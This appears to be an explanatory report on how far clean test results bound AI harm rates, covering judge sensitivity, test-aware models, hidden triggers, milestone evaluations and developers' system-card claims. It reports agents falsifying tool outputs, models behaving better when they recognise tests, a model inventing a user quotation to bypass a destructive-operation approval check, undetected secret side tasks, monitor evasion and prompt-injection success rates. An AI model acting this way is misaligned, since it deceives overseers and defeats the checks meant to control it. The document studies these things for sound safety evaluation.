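In experiments, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide on either of two gates that allow retries. Rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have blocked led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent. Where the log recorded that harm had happened but not when, the certified limit on harm was up to 2.5 times as high.

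This method can also introduce error into the harm rate. If restored runs have up to a 2% chance of differing from what would have happened live, and 5% of episodes need such runs, the error can reach 0.1 percentage points. The predictions also failed when the experimenters told the agent about the gate, and when they started each test run with a clean workspace although live agents shared one.

### Harms that the judge misses

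The *sensitivity* of a judge, written s, is the share of real harms that it flags. After a clean test, the bound is 3/(sn) instead of 3/n, so a judge that misses half of all harms doubles the bound.

False alarms distort the result in the other direction. If the judge correctly passes a share v of harmless sessions and flags a share q of all sessions, the true harm rate is

(q − (1 − v))/(s + v − 1).

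Srivastava derives this correction for a detector that reads a model's internal states, and the same algebra applies to a judge. When harm is rare, a small error in the judge's assumed accuracy on harmless sessions can change the estimate a lot. If a judge catches 80% of harmful sessions, passes 99.6% of harmless ones, and flags 0.5% of all sessions, the estimated harm rate is about 0.13%. If it really passes 99.7% of harmless sessions, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.25%, and if it passes 99.5%, the estimate is zero. A careful reviewer can avoid this problem by reading every flagged session, but nobody can read all the sessions that the judge passed.

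To measure sensitivity, the developer needs sessions known to contain harm. For example, testers might plant k harmful sessions and count how many the judge catches. The next table shows the case where the judge catches all k and flags none of the 10,000 sessions in the main test, with the 5% error probability split equally between the two measurements.

| Planted harms, all caught | Sensitivity is at least | Bound on the harm rate |
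|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1 in 68 |
| 3 | 29% | 1 in 790 |
| 10 | 69% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 30 | 88% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100 | 96% | 1 in 2,600 |

Thirty good examples are therefore nearly enough, and they are easy to get for common violations. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so its sensitivity to that kind of cheat was probably above 97%.

Developers have few or no real examples of catastrophes. They can stage only the kinds they have thought of, which are also the kinds they will have trained the judge to recognise. A flaw that an agent hides in a program may do no harm until months after the judge has read the transcript. High sensitivity to ordinary harms does not help either. If a judge catches all 500 of the payment assistant's $50 billing errors but would miss every $1,000,000 theft, its measured sensitivity is 100%, yet it misses almost all of the average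 loss.

The judge also depends on accurate transcripts. In the evaluation that METR and Redwood Research investigated, more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool outputs that agents had deliberately produced. Greenblatt reports that the agents were experimenting and that the false outputs were easy to notice. More skilful falsification could lower the judge's sensitivity in the sessions that matter most, and the planted examples wouldn't reveal it.

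These effects compound. Suppose 10,000 clean sessions come in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, dangerous inputs are up to three times as common in deployment, the judge catches 70% of harms, and the test omits 0.1% of real use. The bound on the harm rate then rises from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 120, and the bound on the payment assistant's average loss rises from $300 to about $8,600.

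### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model identified the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

More recent models seem to notice tests more often. For the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of simulated situations. In 43% of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes this result in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or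 worse, or by how much.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. If the ratio for Fable 5.2 held generally, a rate measured in an obvious test would be about a fifth of the rate in a less obvious one.

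A model can also behave worse in tests than in deployment. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* reports that Google DeepMind researchers found Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. This error is harmless for an upper bound because it only makes the bound looser. But a developer seldom knows whether testing makes a model behave better or worse.

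If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the bound can be corrected for this, but only crudely. If the model recognises 43% of test sessions and never causes harm in them, and behaves in deployment as it does in the other 57%, then 10,000 test sessions without harm count as 5,700, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,900. This assumes that the model recognises dangerous sessions no more often than ordinary ones, but sessions with an opportunity to do serious harm probably look most like tests. If the model recognises 99% of those, the 10,000 sessions count as 100 and the bound is 3%.

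Developers have begun to qualify clean results accordingly. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is strong evidence of improvement on this test, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It advises considering the result alongside the findings on test awareness.

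Reading a model's written reasoning can help detect whether it recognises a test, since models sometimes write about how they expect to be graded. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario *metagaming*, and warns that it may not stay visible there. A low rate of such remarks therefore doesn't put an upper limit on how often the model recognises a test.

### Hidden triggers

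Srivastava calculates how badly a test can mislead when a model misbehaves only on certain inputs. Compare a safe model with one that behaves identically except when an input contains a trigger. The trigger appears in a share e of test inputs and a larger share d of deployment inputs. L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the average loss in deployment from n random test inputs, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

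(dL/4)·(1 − e)^n.

The last factor is the probability that the test contains no trigger, when the two models produce the same data. If e is 1 in 100,000, d is 10% and L is 1, a test of 10,000 inputs contains no trigger 90.5% of the time. The triggered model's average loss in deployment is 10 percentage points higher than the safe model's. A tester who estimates the midpoint between the two losses is wrong by 5 points for either model.

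The formula gives an expected error of at least 2.3 points. This bound is valid but loose, since a tighter version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2 and raises it to 4.5 points. When the expected number of triggers in the test, n·e, is at most one sixth, the formula as published gives an error of at least 5/24 of dL.

A tester who chooses each input in the light of earlier answers might hope to do better. Srivastava's second result covers a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same chance e of hitting it, however cleverly the tester chooses. The expected error for some model is then at least

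(eL/4)·(1 − n·e).

This result is much weaker than it may appear, because it contains e instead of d. A trigger scattered at random is as rare in deployment as in the test, and in the example the guaranteed error is only about 2 in a million. The result also holds only if deployment has far more possible inputs than the tester can query, since otherwise the tester could try most of them.

If a trigger is common in deployment but testers can't find it, someone in deployment must know something the testers don't. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every deployment input could contain such a trigger and no tester with realistic computing power would find it. This result applies to a deliberate backdoor with a secret key. An accidental fault has no key, but a model that recognises tests could produce a similar gap between testing and deployment by treating any sign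 of real use as the trigger.

These are worst-case results about models constructed for the proof, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. They do rule out the general claim that enough clever questioning will expose any fault.

### Clean results on separate milestones

Some harms require an agent to complete a long task, such as setting up its own servers. Complete successes are too rare to count, so evaluators divide the task into milestones, prepare the starting state for each, and run the agent several times from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what can be inferred if every run fails.

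Their example has four milestones with ten failed runs at each, a record taken from a 2024 evaluation of two Gemini models. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances of passing each milestone in one attempt. The probability of the observed record is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10.

At 97.5% confidence, the evaluator rules out every combination of chances for which this probability is below 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four chances equal 8.8%, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

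Forty failed runs of the whole task would only have shown that the chance of success is at most 8.8%. Showing that it is at most 1 in 16,600 would take about 61,000 failed runs. Multiplying four moderately small numbers, as in multilevel splitting, reduces the number of runs needed, but the result here is an upper confidence bound and not just an estimate.

In deployment, an agent may try many times, and the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row to succeed. Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, a run of four passes can begin at B − 3 points in B attempts. The chance of success is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185 attempts.

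If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. With an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same record supports only ten attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts for which the chance of success stays below 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169, or 185 with the computer-assisted calculation |
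| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | at least 20 |
| Only the attempt itself | 10 |

An evaluator who assumes that failures erase all progress, when the agent saves its work, would overstate the safe number of attempts by a factor of 17 or more. Most software agents can save files, so the last row will often be the realistic one.

All three rows depend on the paper's *transport assumption* that, whatever has happened earlier in deployment, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state. The milestone runs don't test this assumption. An agent that has reached the third milestone by itself may have notes, tools or a partial solution that the evaluators' prepared state lacks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. The calculation also fails if the agent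 learns between attempts, skips a milestone or finds another route.

Dependence between milestones can remove the whole advantage. Suppose some hidden condition, such as a particular phrase in the agent's instructions, is present in 8.8% of campaigns, and the agent passes every milestone when the phrase is there and fails every milestone when it isn't. If the phrase is drawn afresh for every test run, the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, and all 40 runs fail 2.5% of the time, just as they would if the milestones were independent. But the agent completes the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns, whereas independence would imply one in 16,600. The 40 milestone runs therefore can't support a smaller upper bound than 40 runs of the complete task would.

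## Judging frontier developers' safety claims

Suppose a popular assistant handles a billion sessions a day. Before release, its developer ran 10,000 test sessions, fewer than users would generate in a second, and saw no harm. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is then about 3 in 10,000, which permits about 300,000 harms a day.

The table shows how many clean sessions the developer would need to rule out smaller numbers of harms.

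| Average number of harms to rule out | Harm rate | Clean sessions at 95% | Time users take to generate as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 minutes |
| 1 a day | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 days |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | 3 years |
| 1 a century | 1 in 36.5 trillion | 110 trillion | 300 years |

The first row might be good enough for rude answers, but even the last row might not be enough for an attack that kills thousands of people. Forecasts from small tests don't solve this problem, since Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low about a third of the time for dangerous substances. Developers who make claims about catastrophic harm therefore need more evidence than a count of clean sessions.

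### Claims about ability and claims about frequency

A developer can argue that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, or that it *rarely will*. If the first claim is true, the harm won't occur no matter how many sessions the model runs. But passing tests is weak evidence for that claim because, as Kaur points out, when a harm is rare, a model that could produce it is almost as likely to pass as one that couldn't. A single success refutes the claim, so evaluators have to try hard to get one, for example by removing the model's safety training and giving it tools and expert help.

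A claim that a model rarely causes harm applies only to particular users, prompts and safeguards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish two arguments for such a claim in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In both, the model could cause the harm, but in a *control* argument safeguards prevent it, while in a *trustworthiness* argument developers have reason to trust that the model won't. Counts of harms can support either argument, but the strength of that evidence again depends on the number of sessions.

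A developer can also admit that it doesn't know. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next frontier model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI later concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It could then no longer argue that the model was incapable of such attacks, so its case for release had to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

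### Four claims and their evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Fable has the stricter safeguards. The table compares three of the card's claims with one from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Claim | Evidence | Interval | What the data could exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Expert ratings, an exercise with five teams, automated tests | None for the expert ratings | No harm rate |
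| Fable 5.1 rarely works around restrictions | Automated monitoring of internal use, which flagged fewer than 0.01% of completions | None | Unclear without the number of completions |
| Fable 5.1's safeguards resist requests for harmful cyber knowledge | 100 harmful queries from an automated attacker, none successful | None | A success rate above 3% for similar queries and the same attacker |
| GPT-6 Astra misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol | More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, with about half as many serious flags | None in the safety overview | No rate, because the claim is a ratio |

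Anthropic gives intervals for common failures but not for the rarest harms, where readers need them most. As an example of the common case, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless answers to 94.67% of single harmful requests, with a margin of 0.73 percentage points.

The claim about novel weapons is a judgement about the model's ability. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading specialist. Biology experts gave a median of 2. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any of Anthropic's models a 4. These ratings are useful evidence about the model's weaknesses, but nobody can turn them into a harm rate because they aren't a sample of sessions.

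In the team exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others. There are only ten ways to place two teams among five ranks, so even if the specialist teams had taken the top two places, the probability of that happening by chance would be 10%. An exercise this small can't establish that specialists still have an advantage, which is part of what the claim requires.

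The exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if all 16 participants in a scenario had worked independently and failed, up to 17% of similar participants might still succeed. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably stayed below the threshold, but asks what score would have put it above.

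### Counts that depend on what the tester counts

The 0.01% in the monitoring claim is a share of completions, and a long task can contain hundreds of them. If each task has 200 completions and no two flagged completions fall in the same task, the model could work around a restriction in as many as 1 in 50 tasks. In one flagged case, Fable 5.1 made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation.

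The same monitoring found no case of deliberate underperformance on tests, overt malice or long-term deception. With the number of completions monitored, a reader could calculate an upper bound on how often these behaviors occur. If Anthropic had monitored 10 million independent completions, the bound would be 1 in 3.3 million, or 1 in 330,000 if the monitor caught only a tenth of cases. The second figure matters because a deceptive model would try to avoid detection. In one evaluation, Mythos 5.1 completed secret side tasks without detection in up to 22% of attempts.

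Anthropic also ran an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions. For a behaviour that never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 1,400 sessions if all the sessions were independent, and about 1 in 700 if only the scenarios were. Both bounds apply only to the audit's mix of scenarios, which writers chose to provoke unusual behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise and calls this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

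A success rate also depends on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in files and web pages could take over a coding agent. Its older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts when Fable 5.1 ran without the additional probes that look for such instructions. A stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through an older model that answers when Fable 5.1's cyber filters block a request. Counting only the new model's failures would have given a rate of zero, even though users of the product would have been exposed to both models.

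The testing company Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. But in four sessions, testers got one by combining Fable 5.1's answers to harmless-looking requests with the output of a weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could supply comparable material, so the added danger may be small. Still, the claim that testers got no working exploit is true only of Fable 5.1 used alone.

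GPT-6 Astra drew half as many flags as its predecessor in OpenAI's comparison, which is an improvement, but halving alone doesn't establish whether the new rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Even if no task had drawn a particular kind of flag, 54,000 independent tasks would only bound its rate at 1 in 18,000. OpenAI separately warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult conversations do not represent average use.

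### What a company means by "low" risk

Anthropic's broadest claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is "low". In August 2026 it raised this assessment from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It gives no probability, so one reader might take "low" to mean a 1% chance per year and another 1 in 100,000, a difference that would matter to a regulator.

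Outside reviewers can still examine such a claim. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review. METR had access to non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. This finding does not imply that the risk was high.

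The strength of safety evidence also depends on the type of harm. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution, but less about harm from a single action. People have many chances to catch a model that must deceive them for weeks, but they may notice a single bad command only after it has done damage.

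### A null result from a randomised trial

A randomised trial can directly measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Hong and colleagues ran one in 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, while the other relied on the internet.

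In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 10 percentage points fewer completions with AI to 7 points more. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate to about a fifth of the internet group's or nearly tripled it.

The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues also analysed the individual tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which weakly suggests a modest benefit.

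The result also applies only to novices and to models from mid-2025, so even a perfectly precise estimate of zero effect would not carry over to trained biologists or much stronger models. It also would not put an upper bound on the risk from an unusually talented novice, because a trial measures the average effect and a catastrophe may need only one success.

### Legal definitions and numerical limits

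California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of several causes, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

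Both laws quantify the size of a disaster but not its probability. A developer can therefore comply with a requirement to assess catastrophic risk without saying whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 50 or 1 in 50 million.

According to Barrett and colleagues, a numerical claim could state that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a given number of deaths or dollars of damage is at most a given percentage. Suppose a regulator set the limit at 1% a year for disasters as large as California's. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that it met this limit, a developer would need about 300 years of operation without such a disaster. Running more sessions per year doesn't help if the yearly limit stays the same, because each session must then be safer. To show it in less time, the developer would need another kind of evidence.

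Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues against such targets for AI alignment because it lacks aviation's well-defined types of failure, long records and fairly stable conditions. Navaie treats the aviation figure as an analogy and asks instead for stricter evidence as the possible harm becomes worse and harder to reverse.

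A numerical limit is useful mainly because a developer has to commit to it before seeing the results. Anthropic already does this for some abilities. It expects a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on an internal test of real engineering problems. It also looks for a sustained doubling of its research pace that it can attribute to AI.

A numerical limit such as the doubling criterion also needs a rule for whether the central estimate or the upper end of the range counts. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate from November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. The central estimate is just below 2, but the upper end is well above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz objects. For a safety limit, the upper end should count, because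 otherwise a developer could pass just as easily with a less precise measurement.

### Confidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Barrett and colleagues studied a safety case for the claim that an AI system posed no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. Its two main claims were that the system, even without safeguards, would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

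They took a fragment of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated how confident an assessor must be in each one to be 95% confident in the fragment. If the components are independent, the answer is 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%. Adding up the doubts, which doesn't require independence, gives practically the same answer by allowing each component 5%/7, or about 0.7%. If the assessor is only 95% confident in each component, confidence in the fragment falls to 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

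Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could reach 99.3% where a component depends on predicting the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. Making several arguments for the same claim might help. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are wrong. But it is hard to establish that the arguments would fail independently, as it is with separately written versions of a program.

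Researchers have also used language models in place of the experts who estimate such probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

A probability inside a claim is different from confidence in the claim. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and a reader is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the reader thinks the chance could be 1 in 100. The overall chance could then be as high as

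0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100,

or about 1 in 1,700. More than four fifths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering the figure inside the claim to 1 in a million would barely change the total.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer can also combine a test that found no harm with earlier reasons for confidence, such as the system's design. Nobody can realistically supply a full prior distribution for a catastrophe, but *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability research, requires only one or two prior statements about the harm rate. It then uses the worst-case prior consistent with those statements.

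Suppose a developer is 90% confident before testing that the harm rate is at most 1 in a billion, because a separate program checks every action. The developer wants to know the chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior consistent with that confidence puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in a billion and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, because the test would detect a much higher rate more easily and a lower rate would not exceed the limit.

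At 1 in a billion, 10,000 test sessions would almost certainly be clean. At 1 in 10,000, they would be clean with probability 36.8%. After a clean test, the chance that the rate exceeds the limit is therefore at most

(0.1 × 0.368)/(0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 1) = 3.9%.

The next table repeats this calculation for other levels of initial confidence and a stricter limit.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a billion | Largest remaining chance that it exceeds 1 in 10,000 | Largest remaining chance that it exceeds 1 in a million |
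|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 49.8% |
| 90% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.99% |

The clean test is strong evidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in a million. A developer who was 90% confident in the stricter limit before the test is still about 90% confident afterwards.

The method can also put an upper limit on the average harm rate, averaged over all the remaining uncertainty. With 90% initial confidence, this average is at most about 1 in 250,000 after the test, or about 3,900 harms a day at a billion sessions a day. Nearly all of it comes from the initial 10% doubt, so readers of such a result should spend most of their time on the reasons for the 90%.

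### Caps on the damage

An enforced limit on damage works even if the developer is wrong about the harm rate, but it has to cover the combined losses across sessions. With a payment limit of $1,000,000 per session, 10,000 clean sessions bound the average loss at $300 a session. At a billion sessions a day, that bound still allows losses of $300 billion a day. If the bank also stops all payments to new accounts once they reach $50 million in a day, losses through those payments can't exceed $50 million a day, however many sessions go wrong at once.

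Physical barriers can play a similar role for harms without a price. For instance, companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a capable model may help a customer get around the screening. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had to design DNA fragments that would pass screening and assemble into a virus. It met all of the test's five criteria for 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic doubts that the score predicts whether the designs would work in a laboratory, so the result is weak evidence that the barrier has failed. It is still a reason to test the barrier together with the model.

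A safeguard also has to cover all the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of the dangerous exchanges it checks, but 1% of dangerous exchanges bypass it. About 1.1% then get through, which is eleven times the filter's own failure rate of 0.1%. Even a perfect filter would only reduce this to 1%.

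### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can limit exposure by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra before making it more widely available within the company as a coding agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of a model. The version with strong safeguards is available to everyone, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the other.

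If the first n sessions of a release cause no harm, the bound on the harm rate is 3/n. A second stage of n sessions should cause at most three harms on average, while a stage of 10n sessions could cause 30. If each stage doubles the total number of sessions, the developer goes from 10,000 to more than a billion in 17 stages. Staged release suits harms that people notice quickly and can tolerate in small numbers. It gives much less protection against an irreversible catastrophe, which could happen during the first stage.

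After release, monitoring provides far more data than any test. If an update raised the harm rate from zero to 1 in a million sessions, then at a billion sessions a day, a monitor that caught 70% of harms would give its first true alert after about two minutes on average. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, and its internal system alerts people who can stop the work.

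A developer who recalculates the bound during monitoring has to allow for the repeated checks. A simple way is to give the first check half of the 5% error probability, the second a quarter, and so on. If the developer checks after 10,000 clean sessions and then at each tenfold increase up to a billion, the sixth and last check gives a bound of about 7 in a billion, compared with 3 in a billion for a single check at the end. With this modest loosening, all six bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The *e-values* discussed earlier allow continuous checking. With either method, the developer should restart the count after an update or the publication of a new attack, just as after a patch during testing.

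If a monitor checks a billion sessions a day and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless ones, reviewers also face about 100,000 false alarms daily. Monitoring may work worst when a model deliberately hides what it is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage, although OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that the model is less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

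### Whether to ask for a statistical bound

The best argument against demanding a bound is that the calculation leaves out the largest risks. Attackers choose their prompts, models change, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Navaie adds that a capable model has practically unlimited inputs and outputs, so no finite set of tests covers them. A regulator who demands a number may encourage developers to test what they can count and neglect design, security and independent review. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. For catastrophic harm, an outside team that looks for flaws in the developer's safety argument may be more useful than another 100,000 test prompts that produce no failures.

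The best argument for keeping bounds is that they make it clear when evidence is weak. "No harm in 10,000 sessions" sounds more reassuring than "at most 300,000 harms a day", though both describe the same test. Kaur compares this to early drug approvals, when people took the absence of side effects in small trials as proof of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine kept using trials but required them to be larger and planned in advance. A developer can likewise calculate before a test what a clean result would support. For harms in the part of Kaur's audited range where benchmarks are long enough, a bound can directly support a release decision.

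Regulators should require developers to report a bound with every count of test failures. A developer who cites a count already has the numbers needed to calculate the bound, and leaving it out makes the evidence harder to judge. But no developer can honestly certify a catastrophe rate of 1 in a trillion from tests, so regulators shouldn't require that. They should instead require separate evidence about any risk the bound can't exclude.

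### A checklist for readers

1. What exactly counts as harm, and does the claim cover the bare model or the whole product with its safeguards and fallback models?
2. Does the developer claim that the model cannot cause the harm, or that it rarely will? If it cannot, who tried to make it, and with what tools and skills?
3. How many independent trials were there, and how many harms? After a clean test, divide 3 by the number of trials.
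4. How many harms a day or a year would that bound permit at the expected level of use?
5. Who or what judged the results, and what share of deliberately planted harms did that judge catch?
6. Did the test resemble real use, including skilled attackers, and could the model tell the difference?
7. What result would have stopped the release, and did the developer set that limit before testing?
8. If the claimed risk is lower than the bound, which assumption makes up the difference, and who outside the company has checked it?
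9. If the claim is wrong, what limits the damage?
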